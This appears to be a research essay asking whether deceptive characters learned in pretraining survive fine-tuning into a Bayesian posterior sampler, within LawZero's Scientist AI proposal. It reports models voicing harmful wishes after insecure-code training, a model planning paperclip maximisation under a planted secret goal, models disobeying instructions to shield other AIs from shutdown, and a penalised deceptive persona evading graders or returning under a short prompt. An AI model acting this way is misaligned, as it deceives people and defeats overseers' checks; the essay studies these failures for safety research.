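# Do simulated characters survive when a language model is fine-tuned into a posterior sampler?

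## Simulated characters in pretrained models and the proposal for a non-agentic scientist

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the network on a vast body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. It can then write like many different people, including some who want things and lie to get them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, have proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. Some versions of the proposal start with a pretrained language model and train it further, and it is not obvious how that training affects the model's imitations of people.

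### Why predicting text produces characters

A text might mention a car with a failing gearbox and then have someone ask, "Is there anything wrong with it?" If the text began as a mechanic's inspection report, the next words are probably about the gearbox. If it began as a novel about a dealer who must sell the car to pay off a debt, the next words are more likely to be "Runs like new." A network that gave the same probabilities in both cases would predict one of them badly, and training changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to improve its predictions. Over enough documents, this favours weights that track who is writing, what they know and what they want.

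The ideal prediction has a simple form. Let *a* range over the possible writers or speakers:

p(next token | text) = Σₐ p(*a* | text) · p(next token | text, *a*)

The first factor is a guess about who is speaking, and the second is a prediction of what that speaker would write next. Nobody programs this sum into the network, and its actual computation may well be messier. But training loss falls as the network's output gets closer to the left-hand side, and approximating the two factors on the right is a good way to achieve that. The dealer's line can be predicted from the fault in the car and his reason to hide it, so a network that learns to predict such lines also learns something about deception.

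In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has only been pretrained. In the story, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has long wanted it too. David writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks et al. argue that, to produce that ending, the model needs some representation of what Linda and David each believe and want, and of the story's implied author. They call such a character a persona. Both words here mean a coherent pattern of traits, aims and ways of speaking that a model can produce text as.

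The pseudonymous writer janus (2022) and Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) had already discussed language models in these terms. On what has come to be called the simulator view, the network simulates the character, and claims about one do not carry over to the other. For example, the fact that the dealer wants to sell the car doesn't imply that the network wants anything.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do not claim to have originated the idea. They add a name for it, a survey of evidence, and an account of what happens after pretraining. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusting the weights to improve the Assistant's replies. According to the persona selection model, this post-training elicits and refines one of the characters the model learned in pretraining, and the assistant's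 behaviour then depends largely on that character's traits.

Their most telling evidence comes from training that generalizes in odd ways. A model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests may also start to express a wish to harm people. Somebody who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so if training works by shifting the model's estimate of who the Assistant is, one would expect the bad behaviour to spread. The same account explains why the effect goes away when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, since writing it is then no longer evidence of bad character.

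Marks and colleagues also describe a case that bears more directly on what remains in the weights after post-training. When a few words about a secret goal are placed at the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, the model continues with a plan to make paperclips, a stock aim of rogue AIs in stories. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged this. More likely, the model drew on a character learned in pretraining, which a short prompt was enough to bring up. They also cite studies in which the internal features of pretrained models carry over to post-trained ones, which is consistent with post-training mostly changing which character is selected.

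The model's proposers leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. They contrast two pictures. In one, the network has its own agency and only plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons. In the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. The choice between them matters less than it might seem for whether the characters survive, since in both pictures the repertoire of characters comes from pretraining. The larger limitation is that all this evidence concerns training a model to be an assistant, or similar training. Training a model to estimate the probability that statements are true optimises the weights for a different goal.

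### The design of Scientist AI

Bengio and LawZero see this repertoire as a source of danger. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer put into a system, and traces it to two stages of training. It originates in pretraining on text written by people with goals, and is strengthened by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for the results it gets. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worries about both stages. He doesn't blame reward alone because models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It is hard to see what reward that would earn, whereas people often protect their own kind. This argument rests on plausibility, and he mentions no experiment in the interview that separates the two causes, but it explains why a design meant to avoid hidden goals has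 to address pretraining.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the design so far. The design's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns Q(*y* | *x*), the estimated probability that *y* is true given *x*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. A language model, by contrast, outputs the probability that certain words come next.

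The target of the Predictor's training is a Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ),

where P₀ is a prior, a distribution over ways the world might work that favours those with short descriptions, and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* records. Conditioning on the data raises the probability of the hypotheses that explain the records well. By "honest", Bengio and colleagues mean that an answer depends on the prior, the data and the class of models, and on no preference about what the answer will bring about. An honest Predictor in this sense can still be wrong, for want of data or of computing power.

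For questions that are too hard to answer in one pass, the design has a second learned part, the Explainer, which generates a handful of further statements that bear on the question. If the question is whether a conjecture holds, these could be the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor, not the Explainer, estimates how likely the statements are to be true, and the system averages its answer over several sets of statements. The Explainer's statements are also used during training, to train the Predictor to assign probabilities to things that nobody observed directly.

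In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's March 2026 overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the same division but call the parts the "estimator" and the "generator". They ask much less of the generator, which they allow to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator then weighs them.

Two features of the training are supposed to keep goals out of the Predictor. One is contextualization, which rewrites the data before training begins. Human text is full of assertions that are false, insincere or neither true nor false, and a network that learns to continue such text learns to assert the same things. LawZero would therefore rewrite nearly every sentence as a record of who said it and when. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025, which is true whether or not the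 claim is. LawZero would present only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as plain facts.

The truth of the quoted claim becomes a latent variable, which the system has to infer because no record settles it. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include this variable in its explanations whenever the data contain someone asserting a claim. So when the Predictor learns from a record of a man saying that the Earth is flat, it must also assign a probability to the Earth being flat, and it can explain the man's words by his beliefs and the company he keeps. Once the system is trained, a user can ask a question in the syntax used for facts and should get an estimate of what is true, whereas a language model gives what some writer would have said.

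The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that no part of the training may reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its answers lead to once people act on them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. He can make his prediction correct by predicting a loss and throwing the game. A system whose training rewarded accuracy on events it could influence would have the same incentive. The Predictor's training compares its probabilities with a fixed dataset, and results that come in after deployment can enter only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, and LawZero wants to use it this way, as a guardrail that blocks answers or actions with too high a probability of harm.

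Consequence invariance deals only with goals that come from feedback. As worded, it restricts the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network. Ordinary pretraining would meet these restrictions, since its loss also compares predictions with a fixed body of text and ignores what the predictions cause. Yet Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model trained only to match human text, though it has no goals as a predictor, often acts like an agent when someone samples text from it, because the humans it imitates are agents. The proposal relies on contextualization and the choice of initial weights to keep out characters that come from imitation.

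### Random weights or pretrained ones

In LawZero's 2026 work, at least the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. Fornasiere and colleagues start the estimator from random weights. They reason that a random network has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, which are very unlikely to arise by chance. The end point of training, a disinterested scientist, has no goals either, so they can focus on the training path between the two. Bengio and colleagues also rule out a pretrained starting point, and their safety theorem relies on dangerous Predictors being rare in the distribution from which the initial network is drawn.

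LawZero's plainer statements also assume that the network is trained from scratch. LawZero writes that, with contextualized data, the Predictor "never learns to imitate" the deceptive and self-preserving patterns in human writing. That can be true of a network trained only on contextualized data, but a pretrained language model has learned to imitate those patterns before this training begins.

The plan did not always exclude a fine-tuned pretrained model, and it still allows one in the near term. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out two tracks. In the short term, developers can build a guardrail by "fine-tuning an existing frontier model for the generation of explanatory hypotheses", which means training an existing network further. The paper acknowledges that language models adapted this way would not be perfectly reliable. For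 the long term, it proposes training from scratch, because a pretrained model that imitates humans "could thus implicitly embody human-like agency", which Bengio and colleagues want to avoid by the time AI reaches human level. The 2025 paper therefore already raises the concern about inherited characters, but it addresses it only in the long-term system and does not claim that fine-tuning would remove them from the short-term guardrail.

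The published methods nearest to the proposal also begin with pretrained models. For their system's deliberate reasoning, Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper cites work by Edward Hu and others, who fine-tuned language models to sample chains of thought from an approximate posterior. This approach, called amortized inference, trains a network once so that it can then draw explanations without a new search for each question. A model trained this way is a posterior sampler, which should produce each hidden explanation with a probability proportional to how well it fits both the prior and the observed data. One practical reason to start with a language model is that its training text contains many examples of people writing about causes and reasons.

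Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agentic version of Scientist AI would need computing power on the scale of the leading companies, which his nonprofit doesn't have. He wants to persuade those who do with small-scale demonstrations, "using fine-tuning or using smaller models". He expects an early, scrappy system to fall short of some of the mathematical conditions but thinks it would probably be fine as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues rule out starting the real Predictor from a pretrained model, but they add that experiments fine-tuning a language model with their objective and contextualized data could serve as evidence for the framework's advantages.

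So whether the characters survive matters beyond any temporary guardrail. If a fine-tuned model gives honest answers in such an experiment, the objective may have made the model honest throughout, or it may have changed only how the model usually answers, leaving a network that can still write as the car dealer. A bad result would be just as hard to interpret, because the cause might be what the model inherited from pretraining rather than the objective. The Explainer raises the problem in another form. The 2026 statements about random weights concern the Predictor, and Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral, so their reasoning allows a generator built from a pretrained language model.

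LawZero argues that developers cannot reliably suppress a drive that training has built deep into a model, and that it is better to build a system that never acquires the drive. If that is right, it counts against the versions of LawZero's own design that are made by fine-tuning a pretrained model. But LawZero's evidence is a set of cases in which assistants and agents misbehaved despite their safety training, and none of those models had been trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior.

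Fine-tuning a pretrained language model into a posterior sampler might remove its capacity to simulate characters or only suppress it. If the capacity is removed, the representations behind the characters are gone, and restoring a character would take about as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Under suppression, the characters no longer appear in ordinary use, but the weights still contain what supports them, so a suitable prompt or a little more training could bring them back.

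## How a language model is fine-tuned to sample from a posterior

Researchers have turned pretrained language models into posterior samplers with GFlowNet losses, variational training, and reinforcement learning that penalizes drift from the original model. These methods share an optimum when their rewards match. In practice, they differ in the reward they use and in how close the trained model gets to the optimum.

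### The posterior target

A story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." The missing middle might be "She ate a mouse." Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, use this example and treat a model's reasoning in the same way. Call the beginning (or question) X, the ending (or answer) Y, and the hidden text that leads from one to the other Z. A pretrained model, p_LM, gives a probability to any text, so it also gives one to Y after X, summed over everything that could have come between:

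p(Y | X) = Σ_Z p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z)

The first factor is a prior: how plausible this middle is before one has seen the ending. The second is a likelihood: how well the ending follows from it. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the middle given both ends is

p(Z | X, Y) = p_LM(XZY) / Σ_Z′ p_LM(XZ′Y) ∝ p_LM(XZY)

where XZY means the three texts joined together. The denominator is the same for every Z, so the numerators are enough to compare two candidates.

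Computing a numerator takes little compute. One runs the model over the whole text and multiplies the probabilities it gives to each token. Sampling is harder. To write Z from left to right, the model would need the probability of each next token given X, the part of Z written so far, and an ending that comes later, but the network supplies probabilities given only the preceding text. Calculating the needed probabilities would mean adding up the joint probability over every way of finishing Z, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

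Some ways around this need no training. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods repeatedly propose changes to a draft of Z, but good proposals are hard to design for text, and the search starts again with every question. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) considers estimating the posterior from many sampled reasoning chains, but rejects this as too computationally demanding and puts the correct answer into the prompt instead. Hu and colleagues tried a similar prompt on their stories, showing the model the beginning and the ending. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the generated middles at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.4 after GFlowNet fine-tuning and 4.3 for the stories' real middles.

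Every probability in the target comes from the language model. A perfect sampler would therefore reproduce the probabilities that model assigns to each possible middle, including its mistakes. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves the model's inference but not its knowledge. The Predictor has a different posterior, over whether statements are true. The Explainer links the two, and Bengio and colleagues compare its output to the chains of thought in Hu and colleagues' work. So results on this kind of training are more directly relevant to the Explainer than to the Predictor.

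### GFlowNet fine-tuning

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. Researchers had applied the method to molecules and biological sequences, where they want many different good candidates rather than a single best one. Hu and colleagues applied it to text. The model they train, called the policy *q*, starts as a copy of the pretrained model. The frozen original is used to compute the reward, R(Z) = p_LM(XZY), so a policy that samples in proportion to reward samples from the posterior.

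The loss compares pieces of the same text. Write Zᵢ for the first *i* tokens of Z, and R(Zᵢ) for the reward the explanation would earn if it stopped there. Suppose the policy already samples in proportion to reward. Then it writes Zᵢ and stops with probability R(Zᵢ)/C, for some constant C, and it writes a longer version Zⱼ and stops with probability R(Zⱼ)/C. Both probabilities contain the chance of writing Zᵢ to begin with. Dividing one by the other cancels that factor, along with the constant C that nobody can compute, and leaves

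R(Zᵢ) · q(Zᵢ→Zⱼ) · q(stop | Zⱼ) = R(Zⱼ) · q(stop | Zᵢ)

where q(Zᵢ→Zⱼ) is the product of the probabilities of the added tokens. The subtrajectory balance loss measures how far the policy is from this equality, for every pair of stopping points in a text of *n* tokens:

L(Z) = Σ_{0≤i<j≤n} ( log [ R(Zᵢ) · q(Zᵢ→Zⱼ) · q(stop | Zⱼ) / ( R(Zⱼ) · q(stop | Zᵢ) ) ] )²

For example, suppose that at Zᵢ the policy stops with probability 0.6, or adds one particular token with probability 0.2 and then stops with probability 0.9. It ends at the longer text (0.2 × 0.9)/0.6 = 0.3 times as often as at the shorter one. If the two texts have equal rewards, the pair adds (log 0.3)² ≈ 1.45 to the loss, and training reduces this by making the policy less likely to stop at Zᵢ and more likely to add the token and then stop. If the longer text has 0.3 times the reward of the shorter one, the pair adds nothing. When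 every pair in every possible text adds nothing, the policy samples exactly from the posterior.

A perfect policy has zero loss on any text, so the training texts don't have to come from the policy. Hu and colleagues mix samples from the current policy with samples from the same policy at other temperatures, where a high temperature flattens the next-token probabilities and gives more unusual text. They also add texts from a replay buffer, a store of earlier samples ranked by reward. On an arithmetic task, the model got 95.2% of three-number problems right when they filled the buffer beforehand with 50 worked solutions, and 22.6% when the buffer had none. An explanation that never turns up during training has no effect on the loss, however probable it is under the posterior.

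Only one of Hu and colleagues' experiments directly measures whether the trained model matches its target. They prompted GPT-J, an instruction-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its answers were far from uniform, with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution, where zero would mean the two were identical. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced the divergence to 9.75 × 10⁻⁵. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution heavily skewed. All valid numbers earned the same reward, so on average PPO didn't shift probability from one to another. Hu and colleagues concede that supervised training on uniformly drawn numbers would have worked as well, but the GFlowNet loss is meant for targets that can't be sampled directly.

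In their other experiments, the exact posterior can't be computed, so they judge the method by how well the model does the task. They trained models on arithmetic problems with three or four numbers and tested them on problems with five. The GFlowNet model solved 40.7% of these, against 12.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 5.6% after PPO. When classifying sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective, it reached 71.4% accuracy with ten labelled examples, against 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With fifty examples, the supervised model did slightly better, with 89.7% against 87.7%.

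Good answers are weak evidence of posterior sampling, as the arithmetic task shows. Given 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the model trained with PPO just repeated the sum, for a log reward of −2.39, while the GFlowNet model worked it out correctly, for a log reward of −11.72. An exact sampler would write the repetition more than ten thousand times as often as the correct working. The other two problems for which Hu and colleagues print both models' output show the same pattern. They credit the GFlowNet model's success to matching the whole distribution instead of a single peak. But on these numbers, the model seems to have done well partly by failing to match that distribution, presumably because the worked solutions in the buffer kept it close to correct reasoning.

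The target was also often a sharpened posterior. Hu and colleagues raised the reward to the power 1/T and lowered the temperature T during training, to 0.85 for the stories and 0.5 for arithmetic. At T = 0.5, a candidate with three times the reward of another should come up nine times as often. They also trained a model to continue a text without having to fit a given ending. At T = 1, that model would have had nothing to learn, because the pretrained model already samples from that target.

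None of the GFlowNet training changed the original weights. In all these experiments Hu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for hardware efficiency. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, and the dimension they share, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. The rank was 64 for the stories and the arithmetic and 256 for the classification task. For the continuation task, the adapter had 80 million parameters, about 5% as many as the 1.5 billion in the model it was added to. Deleting BA gives back the pretrained model exactly, so these experiments cannot show whether training all the weights would remove anything from the model. In the classification task, the sampler wrote only the reason, and the unmodified pretrained model then read it and gave the answer.

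### Variational training and expectation-maximization

Variational inference replaces a posterior that one cannot sample from with a distribution q(Z) that one can, and then improves *q*. It relies on an identity that holds for any *q*:

log p(Y | X) = E_q[log p(Y | X, Z)] − KL(q(Z) ‖ p(Z | X)) + KL(q(Z) ‖ p(Z | X, Y))

Here E_q is the average over explanations drawn from *q*. The last term is the distance from *q* to the posterior, which nobody can compute directly. It is never negative, so the other two terms together are at most log p(Y | X), which is why they are called the evidence lower bound. The first term is high when the explanations make the answer likely, and the second penalizes explanations that stray from the prior. The left-hand side doesn't depend on *q*, so any change to *q* that raises the bound brings *q* closer to the posterior by the same amount.

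The samples can also be used to change the language model. The expectation-maximization algorithm draws explanations from the approximate posterior, trains the language model to give a higher probability to XZY with those explanations filled in, and repeats. Hu and colleagues ran one round on the classification task. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.2% with ten labelled examples but fell from 81.1% to 78.7% with twenty. Unlike in their main method, the prior and the likelihood change, because they come from the model that the second step updates. Whatever that step changes therefore becomes part of the next round's target.

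Later variational work deals mostly with hard questions, where a model that samples from its prior rarely finds reasoning that leads to the right answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives *q* a hint about the answer during training. The resulting posterior weights each chain of reasoning by its prior probability times its probability of leading to a correct answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) also lets *q* see the question together with the answer. Its additional reason for doing so is that sound reasoning can receive a low reward merely for wording the answer differently from the reference text. *ReGuLaR* (2026) applies the same bound to hidden states that are vectors rather than words. Such hidden states would suit Scientist AI badly, since Bengio and colleagues want explanations that people can inspect.

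### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers who train assistants on human preferences commonly use the objective

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen reference model, *r* is the reward for an output *x*, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start with what happens if one drops the penalty. The optimum then puts all the probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. A perfect reward and perfect exploration would not prevent this collapse, since it is simply what the objective calls for.

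With the penalty, the optimum is the reference model reweighted by the reward:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / C

where C makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out the short proof. Solving this equation for r(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log C − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is constant, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If β is 0.5 and one output earns one more unit of reward than another, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. No finite reward reduces an output's probability to zero, which matters for whether the characters survive.

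The formula also explains why PPO failed to generate uniform random numbers. Every valid number earned the same reward, so exp(r/β) is the same for all of them, and the optimum keeps the reference model's skew. Getting uniform numbers from this objective would require adding −β log π₀(x) to the reward to cancel the prior. The GFlowNet run's target contained no prior, because its reward was the uniform distribution itself. The two runs therefore differed in their targets as well as their algorithms, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare the algorithms.

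The optimum π* is the posterior over explanations, p(Z | X, Y), when the output is Z, β is 1 and the reward is log p(Y | X, Z). In that case exp(r) is the likelihood and J is exactly the evidence lower bound. With other rewards, the word "posterior" means less. If the reward is a human rater's approval, the optimum is something like the pretrained model conditioned on approval, which involves no data about the world. An ordinary chat assistant trained this way is trained toward a posterior in Korbak and colleagues' sense, but that is no reason to call it a disinterested scientist.

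Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one, and the second is a real problem here. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which accepts the Bayesian reading, points out that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping the training at the same distance from the reference model. A finished model's behaviour may therefore depend more on when its developers stopped training than on the formula for the optimum. The direction of the divergence is also a problem. KL(π ‖ π*) is large when the model writes things that are improbable under the target, but it penalises omissions only weakly. A model that reproduces half of the target perfectly and never writes the other half has a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69. The model can therefore settle on a few good explanations and leave out the rest.

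### Larger models and longer reasoning

Hu and colleagues' largest model had 6 billion parameters and wrote explanations of a sentence or less. *GFlowPO* (2026), a method for optimizing prompts, lists later uses of GFlowNets in mathematical reasoning, puzzles and writing prompts for image generators. Most methods that work at a larger scale combine the GFlowNet loss with the KL-regularized target.

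Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, make the combination explicit. They define the GFlowNet reward as R(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), whose normalized form is the optimum that Korbak and colleagues derived, and they train on the trajectory balance loss:

L(y) = ( log [ C · π(y) / R(y) ] )²

This loss is computed on whole responses instead of pairs of stopping points, so the constant C no longer cancels. Averaging log R(y) − log π(y) over several responses to the same question gives an estimate of log C. Since the loss can be computed on text from any source, some processors can continuously fill a replay buffer while another trains the model. On school mathematics problems, with a model of about a billion parameters, this setup was nearly 50 times faster than the only method of comparable accuracy. It was also 1.8% more accurate than a baseline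 built for speed.

In practice, the choice of training text matters, even though the method allows any text. In a summarization test by Bartoldson and colleagues, an automatic judge preferred the model's summaries 82% of the time when training used the newest samples for half the prompts. This fell to 67% when training used them for 40% of the prompts.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, took the approach to models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and to reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens. With the larger model they reached an average of 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. Long texts made the gradients explode, so they divide the log-probabilities by the length of the response. This stabilizes the training but changes the optimum. Setting their loss to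 zero gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( |y| · (r(y)/β − log C) )

where |y| is the number of tokens and *r* is a reward that they standardize within each group of answers. If every response has 1,000 tokens, the effect is the same as dividing β by 1,000. Differences in reward that should have shifted the odds somewhat would then decide them completely. A few hundred training steps probably don't come near so extreme an optimum, but it is a long way from the posterior that the derivation started with.

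FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate log C for each question. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) replaced that network's output with random noise, and accuracy went up slightly. They also gave FlowRL an artificial target with three separate peaks, and its samples came out spread almost evenly instead of concentrated at the peaks. FlowRL's advantage over PPO at mathematics therefore can't have come from an accurate estimate of C. Liu and colleagues' own method drops the extra network and estimates C from the group of responses, much as Bartoldson and colleagues do.

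| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| PPO | 32.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% |
| FlowRL with noise in place of log C | 36.2% |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% |

An AI judge also rated the variety of the solutions on a five-point scale, giving GFlowRL 3.93, FlowRL 2.64 and GRPO 1.21. One would expect more variety from a model closer to its target distribution, but this is much weaker evidence than a measurement like the one with random numbers. Liu and colleagues say that their proof describes the distribution at which the loss is zero and does not guarantee that training reaches it. The mathematics rewards in all this work come from checking the final answer, so the target is the reference model conditioned on a correct final answer, which is quite different from a posterior over explanations of observed data.

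The largest model in this line of work is Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters. It averaged 81.29% on the same benchmarks before any of this training, so it already had nearly all of the ability. Liu and colleagues trained it for only 30 steps because they lacked the hardware for more, and its average rose to 83.35%, compared with 82.40% after 100 steps of GRPO. They expect a pretrained model to need only modest changes at this stage, typically over a few hundred updates.

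## What a posterior objective requires of the simulated characters

After a few hundred updates, a model may still have its characters only because training stopped early, so it is better to start by considering a sampler that has reached the optimum. If that sampler can still write as the car dealer, longer training alone will not remove him.

### Conditioning a mixture of characters

The sum over possible speakers that describes next-token prediction also works for whole explanations. Let *c* range over the characters who might be writing. Given a question X, the pretrained model's distribution over explanations Z is

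p(Z | X) = Σ_c p(c | X) · p(Z | X, c)

Each character has a weight, p(c | X), and its own way of explaining things. Conditioning on an answer or an observed text Y gives another sum of the same form,

p(Z | X, Y) = Σ_c p(c | X, Y) · p(Z | X, Y, c)

with new weights

p(c | X, Y) = p(c | X) · p(Y | X, c) / p(Y | X)

Here p(Y | X, c) is the probability of Y averaged over all the explanations that c might give. A character gains weight if it makes Y more probable than the whole mixture does, and otherwise loses weight.

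Suppose there are two characters: a careful explainer with a prior of 0.9, and an advocate, who argues for one side whatever the facts, with a prior of 0.1. The observed text is one-sided. Its likelihood is 0.02 under the explainer and 0.2 under the advocate, so the advocate's posterior is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.038 ≈ 0.53

A perfect sampler would write more than half of its explanations of this text as the advocate, whereas the pretrained model would do so a tenth of the time. The shift is correct, because one-sided writing is evidence of a one-sided writer. If the two likelihoods were swapped, the advocate's posterior probability would fall to about 0.01. The calculation assumes that one person wrote both the explanation and the observed text, which is the natural reading when a model scores X, Z and Y as a single document.

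Expectation-maximization, which retrains the language model on the sampled explanations, would raise the advocate's probability further. If every training record had these likelihoods and each update fitted the weights exactly, the advocate's prior in the second round would be 0.53 and its posterior 0.92.

A character's weight reaches zero only if its prior or its likelihood is zero, and both are unlikely in a language model. The network turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so every token gets some probability (leaving aside rounding, and sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens). A single character could still have a likelihood of zero, but only if it would never write Y, and even habitual liars tell the truth much of the time. Conditioning on ordinary text changes the characters' weights but leaves the distribution's support, the set of possibilities with probability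 above zero, almost unchanged.

A hard rule can reduce a probability to exactly zero. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, a dialogue system must never curse, so the target multiplies the reference model's probability by 0 for any text that contains a curse and by 1 for every other text. This rule bans texts rather than characters, so a character who curses in half of their texts can still produce the other half. To exclude the advocate this way, the rule would have to ban everything an advocate might write, including many fair and accurate sentences that the explainer would also write. Korbak and colleagues also note that a target may lie outside the distributions that a language model can represent, and a network that gives every token some probability cannot match a zero exactly.

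Sharpening the posterior, as Hu and colleagues did for arithmetic, favours characters who repeat themselves, though it doesn't remove any character that had some weight to begin with. Suppose the explainer and the advocate have equal posteriors, but the explainer's is spread evenly over 100 explanations while the advocate always gives the same one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each text, which leaves the advocate with 100 times the explainer's weight.

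### Penalizing a character

Developers may want more than a posterior. With a KL-regularized objective they can add a penalty for writing as the advocate, and the optimum then multiplies the reference model's probability of each text by exp(r/β). Take the same prior, a reward of −1 for anything the advocate writes and 0 for anything the explainer writes, and β = 0.1. The advocate's odds become

(0.1 / 0.9) × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

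Odds this low are almost equal to the probability, which is about five in a million. A developer who read 10,000 samples would have roughly a 5% chance of seeing the advocate at least once.

Suppose that a new context favours the advocate over the explainer by a factor of a million. The odds on the advocate rise to about 5 to 1, a probability of about 0.83. Likelihood ratios multiply from token to token, so twenty tokens that are each twice as likely under the advocate give a factor of 2²⁰, which is just over a million. The first sentence or two of a novel about a dealer who has to sell a bad car could easily provide that much evidence.

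The figure of 0.83 depends on the network also implementing the optimum in the new context, so that training lowers the advocate's odds there by the same factor of e¹⁰, which may not happen. If the penalty didn't carry over at all, the advocate's probability would be the same as under the reference model, above 0.9999. If the network had learned something broader, such as writing like the explainer in every context, the probability could be close to zero. So the calculation proves only that a network can satisfy this objective perfectly and appear free of the advocate in testing, while 20 tokens are enough to bring the advocate back.

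The example is also kind to the penalty, because it supposes that the reward recognizes everything the advocate writes. Rewards apply to texts. If graders catch the advocate in only half of its texts, its weight is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over everything it writes:

½ × 1 + ½ × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

The advocate's probability then falls from 0.1 to about 0.053. The texts that graders object to almost disappear, but the advocate survives in the texts they accept. This case seems more realistic, since a competent advocate makes misleading claims mainly where nobody can check them.

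The size of β also matters. At β = 1, where the objective can be an ordinary posterior, a penalty of 1 on everything the advocate writes lowers the advocate's probability only to 0.039.

### From the optimum to the network

So far the calculations have concerned the probabilities that a trained network should output. They leave open what the network's weights can still do.

Hu and colleagues guarantee that a network samples exactly from the posterior if its loss is zero. The guarantee assumes that the network has enough capacity and that the source of its training texts could produce any explanation. Even then, it covers only the questions in the training set. On any other prompt, the network's behaviour depends on how the training generalizes.

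Marks and colleagues describe two assistant models whose training generalized in opposite ways. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. It continued as if the words were part of a code notebook file, much as a base model might, so the assistant training seems to have had little effect outside its usual format. In another test, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The text breaks off just before the result, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the user's sentence rather than write its own reply. It gave the result that leads to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model usually split its probability about evenly. Here the training had changed what the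 model writes for somebody other than the Assistant. Neither model was a posterior sampler, but the two cases are reason not to assume that fine-tuning affects only text in its training format, or that it affects all other text equally.

A system may also contain more than the network that developers trained. In Hu and colleagues' classification task, the frozen pretrained model wrote the answer, and that step has its own mixture:

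p_LM(Y | X, Z) = Σ_c p(c | X, Z) · p(Y | X, Z, c)

Training the sampler doesn't change this sum, because the frozen model keeps every character it had. The explanation can even select one of them. If Z reads like sales talk, the frozen model will give more weight to a salesman when it writes the answer. A researcher who tests only the sampler can therefore miss characters that remain in the frozen model. Developers can avoid this by discarding the frozen model after training and having the sampler write the answer too, but the sampler will still have learned from a target in which every character had its weight.

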